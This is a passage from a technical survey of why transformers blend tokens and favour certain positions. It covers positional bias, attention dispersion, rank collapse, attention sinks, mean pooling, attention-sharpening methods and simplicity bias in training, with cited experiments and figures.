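Kim and colleagues measured the effect by simulating ten random tokens and counting how often the nearer of two earlier tokens got the higher logit. A rate of 50% means no preference. For vectors of length 16 that share a component, as real models' token vectors tend to, the rate was 64% with normalisation and 59% with both normalisation and residual connections. For vectors of length 64, it was about 55% with or without residual connections.

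This result is compatible with the uniform averaging in Chowdhury's model. Kim and colleagues used the same vectors as queries and keys, so tokens with similar vectors attended to each other. A real untrained model produces queries and keys by multiplying the vectors by two unrelated random matrices, which should remove any systematic link between similarity and attention. The preference for recent tokens could return if training makes similar tokens attend to each other, but Kim and colleagues did not test trained weights or rotary encoding.

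### Does pretraining leave the pattern in place?

Chowdhury argues that the transformer favours some positions before any training. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, influence averaged over 200 texts from a question-answering dataset was also high at both ends and low in between, as in the untrained model. The highest value was about 1,000 times the lowest, a ratio ten times that of the untrained model. Pretraining also added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the pretrained model had peaks at the joins and the untrained one did not. The model had therefore learned to respond to changes of content.

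But the similar shapes before and after training may have different causes. The rise at the end covers one token in the untrained model, but the last 10% to 15% of the input, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens, in the pretrained model. Chowdhury attributes this widening to training, which makes sense because recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. The pretrained model's preference for recent text may therefore be mostly learned, even though the untrained model already has a spike in the same place.

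Chowdhury trained a new copy of the model for 100 steps to follow the change over time. The local peaks appeared within about 50 steps, while the middle stayed low compared with the last token. This run used about 205,000 tokens from 50 documents, far too little to show what full pretraining could do.

The paper also suggests why training might not remove the bias. A token with little influence on the output also receives a weak training signal, so the model should be slow to learn to use it. Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer networks with positional encodings on data where the correct item was always in the middle, and the networks learned to favour the middle over either end by more than 50 percentage points. Training can therefore overcome the weak signal in a shallow network, but these inputs were very short, and the problem should be worse in a deep network with a long input.

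### Measuring the mix in pretrained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues studied ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Their theory uses the same kind of mixture as Chowdhury's, but the attention share, λ, can differ between layers. They estimated λ from the lengths of the vectors that each layer adds together. For example, if attention adds a vector one tenth as long as the incoming vector and pointing the same way, λ is 1/11.

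They proved that three parts of the design shift influence in predictable directions, provided that later tokens attend further towards the end of the input than earlier tokens do. More layers of causal attention shift influence towards the start, while a larger residual share and a positional encoding that favours recent tokens each shift it towards the end. The condition held almost exactly in the models' average attention patterns.

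The theory also predicts that all influence goes to the first token if the values of λ add up to infinity as layers are added, as in a network without residual connections, while later tokens keep some influence if the total stays finite. Any constant mix, including Chowdhury's, therefore eventually gives the first token all the influence. Real models have a finite number of layers, so the first token's share depends on how large the total is.

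To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted each model's influence profile on 256-token texts from three collections and compared it with the measured one. They defined the error as how far, on average, influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a percentage of the input's length. The error was 62% for the attention-only prediction, 60% with a fixed half-and-half mix and 9% with the estimated mix. The estimated mix's advantage was less consistent on 2,048-token texts. It reduced the error from the fixed mix's 74% to 6% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 15% to 14% for BLOOM-7B1.

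They also measured influence without gradients, by setting one token's vector to zero and recording how the score of the predicted word changed. With this method, the average error of the estimated mix was 10%, so the result doesn't depend on measuring tiny changes.

Chowdhury fairly objects that using the argument as evidence about architecture is partly circular, because the values of λ come from trained models. For the models with rotary encoding, the attention patterns used in the prediction also come from the trained model. For those with ALiBi, a decay mask that doesn't depend on the text, Herasimchyk and colleagues could remove the effect of content from the attention patterns, but they still used the trained models' values of λ. Their results show that a simple description of how information moves can account for much of a trained model's profile, but not that the profile existed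 before training.

An intervention gives better evidence that the mix helps cause the bias. In six of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual path alone. They had predicted how this would change the influence of the first 26 and the last 26 positions. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The measured changes were generally smaller than predicted, probably because later layers respond to the altered vectors. In BLOOM-7B1, for instance, weakening attention lowered the share of influence at the start by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21.

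### Similar designs, different biases

A causal mask and residual connections don't guarantee high influence at both ends. Huan and Yuan (2026) analyse a more general model in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* and conclude that neither one forces this shape by itself. In their analysis, the residual path can preserve a preference for late tokens that arises elsewhere in the network, but it doesn't create one. They prove that both ends have more influence than the middle only under extra conditions on how strong the different paths are. In a three-token counterexample from Herasimchyk and colleagues, the last token gives 98% of its attention to the middle token, which attends almost entirely to itself, and the middle token ends up with about 84% of the influence.

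Trained networks differ too. Wu and colleagues also trained networks with residual connections on their lookup task, with correct items spread evenly over positions. They then tested these networks on lists in which the same item appeared twice and only one copy had the correct label. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each network was when the correct copy came first and the other last than when the order was reversed. A negative number means that the network favoured the last position.

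| Positional information | 2 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | +27 | +14 |
| Causal mask and decay mask | −16 | +9 |
| Causal mask and rotary encoding | +39 | +44 |

All six networks had a causal mask and residual connections, but one favoured late items, and the strength of the bias varied widely among the others. Adding layers strengthened the preference for early items in two rows and weakened it in the third. Accuracy at the middle and last positions differed by less than 2 points in every network except the two-layer one with a decay mask, so most of these networks favoured the beginning but not the end. Among the networks trained on unbiased data, only a ten-layer one with rotary encoding clearly favoured both ends.

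Large language models show similar variation. At 2,048 tokens, Herasimchyk and colleagues found peaks of influence at both ends in all ten models they studied, but the relative size of the peaks varied. They also cite a multilingual study by Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, which found that position effects depended on the model and the language, and that some models favoured late positions. Differences between models could come from their positional encodings, their depth or their training. Differences between languages within one model can't come from its architecture alone, because the architecture is the same for every language.

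A layer-by-layer study by Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh found that position biases persisted even when the words of a text were scrambled. This suggests that the biases don't depend on meaning, but it doesn't show that they come from the architecture, because a learned rule such as "rely on the most recent words" would also survive scrambling. To separate the effects of architecture and training, researchers would need to repeat the measurements on untrained copies of the models, or on copies trained on different data.

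Architecture can therefore explain why preferences for the beginning or the end are common, but we can't use it to predict which one a particular trained model will have. Architecture matters more when it limits what a model can learn. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data with the correct item always in the middle. The network with a causal mask and no positional encoding still favoured the first item over the middle one by 23 points, while networks with positional encodings learned to favour the middle. Most current language models have positional encodings, so their training data can strengthen or reverse their initial preferences.

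## Why does a transformer blend many tokens when the task needs one?

A transformer can return something close to an average of many tokens even when it has learned which one matters. One reason is dispersion. Veličković and colleagues proved that in a long input, the small weights of many irrelevant tokens can together exceed the weight of the relevant one, whatever the training data. Blending also builds up from one layer to the next, and some systems average token vectors by design.

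### Why attention weights shrink as the input grows

Suppose that all attention logits lie between m and M, and call the difference M − m the spread, δ. The weight of token k is exp(e_k) divided by the sum of n such terms, one for each token. The numerator is at most exp(M), and each term in the sum is at least exp(m), so the weight is at most exp(M)/(n exp(m)), or exp(δ)/n. Swapping m and M gives the lower bound:

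$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; \alpha_k \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

If δ stays fixed while n grows, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, so no token can keep a fixed share of the attention. Some versions of softmax first divide the logits by a number θ called the temperature, which is normally 1. In that case, δ/θ replaces δ in the bounds.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that the spread of the logits stays bounded in a standard transformer. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of starting vectors. Attention outputs weighted averages, which stay within the range of their input vectors, and the feed-forward networks are continuous, so they map bounded sets to bounded sets. The logits therefore have limits that don't depend on the input's length. The proof doesn't cover a decay mask such as ALiBi, because its penalty grows with distance without limit, but such a mask keeps attention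 sharp only on nearby tokens.

The length at which dispersion becomes a problem depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. Consider an idealised case in which one relevant token has a logit 5.69 above all the others, which are equal. Its weight is then

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{5.69}}{e^{5.69} + n - 1}$$

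The table gives this weight for three input lengths. It also shows the head's output when the relevant item has the value 9 and the others average 5, and the spread the head would need to keep the weight at 0.95.

| Tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Output | Spread needed for a weight of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 5.0 | 14.5 |

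With 100,000 tokens, the output is almost exactly the average of the irrelevant items. This is the best case for a spread of 5.69, because raising any other logit would take weight away from the relevant token.

The last column is more encouraging, because the spread needed grows only with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase. The largest spread in any head of Gemma 2B was 14.78, which in the idealised case is enough to put a weight of 0.96 on one token among 100,000. Every head will therefore disperse eventually, but some could stay sharp at lengths where a typical head already weights tokens almost equally.

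Models could in principle learn a larger spread of logits, but training on short inputs does little to produce one. Once the relevant token has an attention weight of 0.95, raising its logit further barely changes the output, so the training signal fades. A larger spread also requires larger query and key weights, and Veličković and colleagues note that errors in the training labels discourage large weights.

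### Finding the maximum in ever larger sets

Veličković and colleagues studied dispersion by training a network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set. The training sets had at most 16 items. On sets of that size, the head put nearly all its attention on the largest item, and the network was 98.6% accurate. On larger sets, the attention weights moved towards uniformity and accuracy fell to 81.3% with 256 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, averaged over ten training runs.

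Dispersion may not explain all of this drop. In a larger set drawn from the same range, the largest items lie closer together, so the network is more likely to give the wrong item the highest logit. For this reason, Veličković and colleagues warn that forcing a trained network to attend only to the top-scoring item can reduce accuracy. Mohsenvand's networks, by contrast, ranked the items correctly and recovered almost completely once a hard count replaced the soft one.

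Larger models show signs of the same effect. When Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list, its attention became more evenly spread as the list got longer. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dispersion as the cause of failures when models search through about a million tokens of documents. But a small attention weight doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. If the irrelevant tokens' value vectors are small or cancel out, the relevant token can still dominate the output, and later layers can amplify it. The theory guarantees errors on some sufficiently long inputs, but not on every input of a given length.

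Dispersion is a limit of softmax attention rather than a learned shortcut, because the head has learned the intended rule but can't apply it sharply enough to larger sets. Training data can still affect the size at which this happens, since training on longer inputs favours a larger spread of logits. A network may also output an average because it has not yet learned anything better, but that comes from the training process.

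### Blending from layer to layer

Dispersion concerns a single attention layer, but blending also compounds across layers. If three tokens have the values 9, 2 and 1, and each attends equally to every token visible under a causal mask, the values become 9, 5.5 and 4 after one layer and 9, 7.25 and about 6.2 after two. After ten layers, all three are within 0.02 of 9. The values converge on the first token's value, not on the mean, as Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts.

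Researchers call this convergence *rank collapse* because the matrix whose rows are the token vectors approaches one with identical rows, which has rank 1. Residual connections slow the process. If each layer keeps half of a token's own value, ten layers turn 9, 2 and 1 into 9, 8.6 and 8.3, which are close but still distinguishable.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, produced rank collapse in small language models with 12 and 24 layers by weakening the residual connections during training. Collapse occurred only when those connections were at 2% or 3% of their normal strength. The collapsed models had close to uniform attention and predicted text barely better than a model that uses only the frequency of each token.

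The collapsed models didn't recover with further training. When all tokens have the same vector, moving attention from one to another changes nothing, so training has no signal for adjusting the queries and keys. Hofmann and Mäder tried adding several terms to the training loss that penalised similar vectors, but none repaired the collapse. Gradually restoring the residual connections to full strength made the vectors distinct again in all 18 models. However, every recovered model still predicted text worse than one that had never collapsed.

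With the residual connections intact, neither larger initial weights nor gradually increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, caused collapse. Complete rank collapse is therefore unlikely to explain ordinary errors in a working language model. Milder blending could still make tokens hard to tell apart. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call excessive blending "over-mixing", whether it is caused by depth or input length.

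In long texts, averaging can cause *representational collapse*, in which the vectors of the last two tokens become almost identical. If a long text ends with the same word twice, the second copy averages over only one more token than the first, which hardly changes the result. Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse but not the reverse, so two tokens can become almost indistinguishable while the rest remain distinct.

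The same problem arose earlier in graph neural networks, which update each point in a graph by combining information from its neighbours. Researchers call it over-smoothing. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares it to stirring paints on a palette until only one colour is left. Designers of graph networks often avoid it by using only two or three layers. Large language models have dozens, so they need another way to limit mixing.

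### Attention to the first token as a defence

Barbero and colleagues argue that language models limit mixing by sending much of their attention to the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. A token that receives much attention regardless of its meaning is called an *attention sink*. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the marker receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt.

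This works because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and the marker's value vector can be very short. Suppose a head gives the marker a weight of 0.9 and the marker's value is close to zero. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so the head's output is about a tenth of their average. The residual connection adds this small output to the token's own vector, which barely changes. This effectively switches the head off, which softmax can't do directly because its weights must add up to 1.

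Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the marker.

If sinks exist to prevent over-mixing, they should be more common in models that are deeper or train on longer inputs, and both predictions held. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. These models differ in more than depth, so Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters, changing only the length of the training inputs. Sinks were almost absent with inputs of 128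 tokens and became much more common with longer ones, although all the models learned to predict text about equally well.

Direct evidence that sinks protect a model is harder to interpret. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the marker. But removing the marker also gives the model unfamiliar input. In one of their small models, trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could therefore come partly from a general breakdown.

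A small model without a fixed marker still formed sinks at the first token, in 65% of its heads by a looser threshold of 0.3, and predicted text just as well as one with a fixed marker. Sinks therefore seem to depend on the first position rather than the marker, probably because every later token can attend to that position.

A preference for the first position may therefore help a model avoid over-averaging. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out that attention sinks arise simply because heads often have nothing useful to retrieve. Attention to a sink also differs from the influence measured in untrained models, because a token with a very short value vector can receive most of the attention but pass on little of its content.

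### Averaging on purpose in text embeddings

Some systems literally take an average. A dense retriever represents a text as a single vector, called a text embedding. The standard way to make one is *mean pooling*, which averages the final vectors of all the tokens.

Very different texts can have the same average token vector. For example, a text with the token vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the mean (1, 1), and so does a text with (0, 0) and (2, 2). The vectors vary in different directions in the two texts, but an embedding that is only the mean loses this difference.

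Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens in practice. For each pair of texts, they scaled the vectors so that each mean had length 1, then calculated

$$\text{SOCM} = (1 - d_\mu)\, d_\Sigma$$

where d_μ is the distance between the means and d_Σ is the difference in how the token vectors spread around them, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is high when two texts have similar means but different spreads. For the two texts above, d_μ is 0 and d_Σ is 0.5, so the score is 0.5.

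Hara and colleagues applied the measure to 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. The average score was 0.396 for BERT, which wasn't trained to produce embeddings, but 0.029 and 0.018 for E5-base and GTE-base, two embedding models built from BERT. Seven of the eight embedding models tested scored lower than the models they were built from. The exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which scored 0.313, compared with 0.242 for its base model.

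The main reason appears to be that the token vectors within each text become more alike. Embedding models usually learn by contrastive training, which moves the embeddings of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. This training acts on the average of a text's token vectors, so it favours models that put useful information into every vector, where averaging will preserve it. GTE-base's final token vectors were much more tightly clustered than BERT's. Mean pooling loses little information in such a model because attention has already done most of the blending.

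SOCM measures only the information lost in the final averaging, so it doesn't detect information lost earlier. If a model gave every token in a text the same vector, d_Σ and the SOCM score would both be 0, even if the model had ignored everything after the first sentence. Low scores are therefore compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that embedding models can learn to summarise only one part of a document.

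Models with lower scores tended to do better on MTEB, a standard set of embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.68). But the comparison covered only 12 models and included the ones without embedding training, which would likely do worse for other reasons too.

A vector that represents a document's general subject should draw on many tokens, but averaging them can hide the answer when a search query concerns one sentence in a long document.

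### Sharpening attention by rescaling the logits

The proof of dispersion assumes that softmax covers all n tokens, that the logits are bounded and that the temperature is fixed. Most remedies drop one of these assumptions.

Veličković and colleagues made the temperature depend on how evenly attention is spread. When attention is very even, their method lowers the temperature, which increases the differences between the logits. They added this to the trained maximum-finding network without changing its weights. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384. These gains are reliable but small, and Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that the method only postpones dispersion.

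The adaptive temperature was also harder to use in a full language model. Gemma 2B often splits a number into several tokens, so a head may need to attend to all of them, and a rule designed to favour a single token didn't work well. Training Gemma with the adaptive temperature in place improved its results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, but results on a few, including two kinds of sorting, got worse.

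A second approach multiplies the logits by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Suppose the relevant token's logit is g above the others, and the method multiplies all logits by s ln n. Since exp(sg ln n) equals n to the power sg, the relevant token's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg} + n - 1}$$

If sg is above 1, the weight now rises with length. For sg = 1.2, it is 0.84 at 4,000 tokens and 0.91 at 100,000. If sg is below 1, attention still disperses as length grows. For sg = 0.8, the weight falls from 0.16 to 0.09 over the same range. The method therefore works only for heads that already separate relevant from irrelevant tokens well enough.

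Too much scaling causes the opposite problem. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified layer in which each token's vector serves as its own query, key and value, so every token matches itself best. If the scaling is too weak, all the tokens move towards a single direction, as in rank collapse, and if it is too strong, each token attends only to itself and attention no longer moves information between tokens. The boundary lies at a factor proportional to log n, which agrees with the scaling in Alibaba's Qwen models. The exact rate depends on the assumptions, and Chen and colleagues cite an analysis with random logits that gives the square root of log n instead.

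Logarithmic scaling adds little computation because it only multiplies existing scores. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) lists it among the current ways to counter dispersion when a model processes inputs longer than those it was trained on. *SharpDraft* (2026) uses a related rule in a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. The small model's guesses get worse as the text grows.

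### Sharpening attention by leaving tokens out

Other methods give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. One is α-entmax, which replaces the exponential in softmax with a cut-off:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)\, z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here α is a setting that controls how readily weights become zero, not an attention weight. The brackets turn negative numbers into zero, and the cut-off τ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. In the starred list, the starred item has a score of 4 and the rest have 0. With α = 1.5, τ is 1, so the starred item gets a weight of (2 − 1)² = 1 and the others get zero because 0 − 1 is negative. This holds for a list of any length, whereas softmax gives the starred item a weight of only about 0.05 in a list of a thousand.

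The result depends on how far the relevant item's score exceeds the others. If its score is only 1, the other items also get some weight, and its own share falls towards 1/4 as the list grows, so the head returns mostly an average of the other items. If many irrelevant items score nearly as high as the relevant one, α-entmax gives them weight too.

A fixed α-entmax can also exclude too many tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) points out that random logits cover a wider range in a longer input, so fewer tokens stay above the cut-off. The paper introduces ASEntmax, in which each head learns how to rescale its logits with length, and compares it with ordinary softmax, the logarithmic method SSMax, and *top-k* attention, which keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. All the models were small and trained on sequences of 64 tokens. The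 table gives the percentage of longer sequences that each model answered entirely correctly.

| Attention | Lookup, 256 times longer | Lookup, 1,024 times longer | Reversing, 4 times longer | Copying, 64 times longer | Sorting, 4 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 0.0 |
| Top-k (k = 32) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SSMax | 90.6 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
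| ASEntmax | 99.0 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 86.6 | 79.7 |

Top-k attention can't disperse, because at most 32 tokens share the weight. Yet it did worse than softmax at lookup and copying, so sharp attention isn't enough if a model keeps the wrong tokens or too few of them. Dispersion also can't fully explain softmax's failures. Softmax still did well at lookup on sequences 256 times longer than in training, but it couldn't reverse sequences only twice as long, perhaps because reversing depends on exact positions. No method could sort sequences eight times longer than those in training.

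Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on inputs of 2,048 tokens and tested them on finding a passkey in a longer text. At about 16,000 tokens, the softmax model found it 0.8% of the time, SSMax 75.2% and ASEntmax 97.4%. Plain α-entmax found it 1.2% of the time, so it seems that most of the improvement comes from adjusting the scale with input length and that zero weights help mainly when combined with this adjustment. On a harder version of the task, even ASEntmax reached 25.4% at about 8,000 tokens. The models performed about equally on ordinary short tasks.

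The main drawback of α-entmax is the computation it requires. A model must still score every pair of tokens before it can discard any, so zero weights save less time than one might expect. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by dividing the input into blocks of tokens. The model scores a summary of each block, uses α-entmax to decide which blocks to keep, and then applies softmax to the tokens in those blocks.

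With about three quarters of the blocks left out, an 8-billion-parameter model using DashAttention scored 83.6% on RULER, a set of long-input tasks, compared with 85.3% for full attention. InfLLMv2, which keeps a fixed number of blocks, scored 78.9%. The loss was greater on the hardest lookup task, where accuracy fell from 96% with full attention to 86% with DashAttention. With almost 94% of blocks left out, DashAttention generated text up to 3.4 times as fast as a standard implementation of full attention, but leaving out more blocks also lowers accuracy. These models had trained on inputs of the same length as the tests, about 16,000 tokens, so the results show how much accuracy is lost by discarding tokens, rather than how well the method prevents dispersion on inputs longer than any in training.

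### Counting only the tokens that matter

Removing irrelevant tokens from the attention average still leaves a problem with position. Many tasks require the most recent relevant item, such as the latest value of a variable. Ordinary relative positions count every irrelevant token in between, so a longer gap can weaken attention to the right item or produce a distance that never occurred in training.

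Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) introduced *threshold relative attention* (TRA), which drops the assumption that every token counts towards distance. It first removes all tokens with a logit of zero or below. It then counts distance only among the remaining tokens and lowers each one's score according to that distance, at a rate the model learns. If 500 irrelevant tokens follow a variable's value, the value is still the nearest relevant item.

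Opper and colleagues tested this on small four-layer models. In one task, the input is a series of write, ignore and read instructions, each followed by a 0 or 1, and the model must recall the digit after the latest write. Threshold relative attention was 100% accurate even when nearly all the instructions were "ignore", whereas a model with rotary encoding scored 72.8%. In another task, the model must locate an earlier copy of a symbol and output what came after it. After training on sequences of up to 50 symbols, threshold relative attention scored 99.3% on sequences of 200 to 300, and all eight alternatives scored 0%.

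One of those alternatives, the Differential Transformer, is designed to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens but keeps rotary encoding. Its failure supports Opper and colleagues' view that reducing noise is not enough when distances between tokens also become unfamiliar. Another alternative used the same kind of learned decay but counted every token, and it also failed.

Threshold relative attention has a built-in preference for recent items, which doesn't suit every task. When a model had to report the symbol after the first match instead of the last, the method scored 95.6% on longer sequences, while CoPE, another method that counts positions by content, scored 100%. On ordinary text, a model using the method, with about 100 million parameters, kept its predictions stable on inputs 32 times longer than those in training, but the Differential Transformer predicted text slightly better at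 the training length. Opper and colleagues did not test larger models, so it is unclear whether a hard threshold would remove tokens that a large language model needs.

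## Why does training settle on a shortcut, and when does it move past it?

Averaging is one of the first useful rules a network learns in training. Some networks then move on to the intended rule, while others keep averaging. The outcome depends largely on the examples where averaging fails, and on whether small changes to the weights can lead from averaging to the intended rule.

### Predictive features and easy ones

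Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes that lower the loss, without comparing complete rules. A network can therefore learn a rule that is easy to build and removes most of the loss long before it learns a harder rule that removes all of it. The resulting tendency to learn simple functions or statistics before complex ones is called *simplicity bias*.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) summarises earlier work by Hermann and colleagues that separates two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Suppose the task is to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, and in 90% of the training examples the first number alone gives the right answer. The sum is more predictive, but the first number is more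 available because the network needs to read only one number. In the starred lists, all three rules predicted the training answers perfectly, so only availability could favour one of them.

Learning an easy feature also weakens the training signal for learning a harder one. If the easy feature raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.99, the signal to raise it further falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The signal stays strong on anti-shortcut examples, where the easy feature points to the wrong answer and the probability of the right one is low. A few such examples can have a large effect, but without any, training does little to reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut.

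### Language models start with token frequencies

The simplest useful rule for a language model is to predict each token according to its overall frequency, regardless of context. A slightly better rule is to use the previous token as well. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that language models learn these rules in that order. They studied Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. The group has published copies of the models saved throughout training.

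Belrose and colleagues generated artificial text to see which statistics a model relied on at each stage of training. In one version, each token appeared at random with its usual frequency. In another, its probability also depended on the token before it. A model that relies only on these frequencies should predict such text better than one that also relies on grammar or a consistent topic.

The models' loss reached its low point first on the single-token text and soon after on the token-pair text, both between about 64 and 256 training steps. The losses then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that the artificial text lacked. Later they fell again, apparently because the models had learned to estimate a text's statistics from the text itself.

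Image classifiers went through similar stages. Early in training, changing only the averages and correlations of a picture's pixels to match another category often changed the classifier's answer. With ten categories, one network put over 40% of the edited pictures in the new category.

Belrose and colleagues motivate this order with a series expansion of the expected loss. For an input x that is a single number with mean μ, it is

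$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

Each term in the Taylor expansion of the loss multiplies a statistic of the data by a derivative of the loss. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of tokens, pairs and longer sequences correspond to successive orders of this expansion. The terms' divisors grow quickly (2, 6, 24 and so on), so the more complex statistics should contribute little at first. This makes it plausible that models learn simpler statistics first, but doesn't prove it, because training also changes the derivatives.

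Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two follow-ups from 2025 that support the finding. Michaelov and colleagues found that, across model sizes and architectures, models' predictions correlate first with the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. Chang and Bergen found that a small subnetwork that predicts from token pairs forms early in training. Biderman and colleagues also suggest that training may instead favour the most common patterns in the data, which happen to be simple.

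Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied dependencies beyond those between neighbouring tokens. They made artificial copies of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each copy kept only the dependencies among a limited number of tokens. They then trained a small BERT-like model on the real articles and tested it on the copies. For about the first 20 passes through the data, the model's loss was similar on all the copies. After about 60 passes, the model had stopped improving on the copies with the simplest dependencies but was still improving on those with more complex ones.

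Language models move past relying on token frequencies alone because ordinary text contains so much evidence that a word's probability depends on its context. For instance, "York" is far more common after "New" than elsewhere.

### From overall counts to the previous token

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied the same change in a setting simple enough to analyse. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new chain with two or three symbols and random probabilities, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

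Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A B A B A. Five of the nine symbols are A, so a rule based on overall counts gives A a probability of about 5/9. A better rule counts only the symbols that came after an earlier A. If symbol j has followed symbol i on c_ij occasions, out of N_i occasions on which any symbol followed i, and there are k different symbols, the estimated probability of j after i is

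$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

Here B has followed A four times out of four, so its probability is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 5/6. The two rules favour different symbols, even when the sequence is longer. After 99 alternating symbols, the first rule gives A a probability of about 0.51, while the second gives B 0.98.

The overall count is a clear case of over-averaging. One attention head can compute it by giving every token the same weight. The better rule takes two layers. In the first layer, each token attends to the token before it and records which token it was. In the second, the current A attends only to tokens that came after an A. Researchers call this an *induction head*.

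Training went through three stages. The networks began by giving every symbol the same probability. Their loss then dropped quickly to about what they would get by predicting from overall symbol counts alone. It improved only slightly for a long time, until a second sudden drop brought it close to the best possible value. In networks with only one layer, the second drop never happened. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, larger networks went through four stages, starting with equal probabilities and then using single symbols, pairs and finally triples.

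Part of the delay occurs because the layers depend on each other. A record of each token's predecessor is useless until the second layer compares it with the current token. In a simplified network, Edelman and colleagues calculated that the first training step moves the second layer in the right direction, but mainly makes the first layer attend to the current token instead of the previous one. The previous token gets the largest weight only after the second step. If the second layer learns slowly, the network meanwhile computes something close to the overall count. Edelman and colleagues believe that a similar process occurs in the transformers, although the simplified network spent little or no time at the overall count.

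The overall count also seems to delay the learning of the better rule. Edelman and colleagues trained other transformers on chains in which the overall count does not help predict the next symbol. (A two-symbol chain that is equally likely to switch from either symbol has this property, because it spends half its time on each.) These transformers learned the better rule much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. A partly useful rule can therefore slow learning even if the network eventually abandons it.

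### How much data does it take to use meaning instead of position?

With too little data, even perfect training could end at a positional rule, because that rule may fit the examples best. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) showed this for a single attention layer in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. The layer had to imitate a target that combined a sentence's tokens partly by position and partly by content. It could do so with positional attention, in which tokens attend to each other based on their positions, or with semantic attention, which depends on their meaning.

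Cui and colleagues calculated which solution gives the lowest training loss when both the number of training sentences n and the length of the token vectors d are very large. When the ratio n/d is low, the best solution is positional. As the ratio increases, the best solution switches abruptly to a semantic one, at a point that also depends on how much the target itself relies on position. A likely reason is that positional attention in a short sentence requires estimating only a few numbers, whereas semantic attention requires the layer to find the right direction in d dimensions.

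Cui and colleagues also compared the attention layer with a simpler linear model that can only use position. The attention layer did better only once it had enough data to learn the semantic solution.

This result concerns the lowest point of the training loss, not the path that training takes. The loss can have both a positional and a semantic minimum, so a network could still get stuck in the worse one. The positional solution is also only partly a shortcut here, because position is part of the target. But the calculation shows that a network can rely on position simply because it has seen too few examples, even when the answers are not concentrated in particular positions.

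### Rules that fit only the training range

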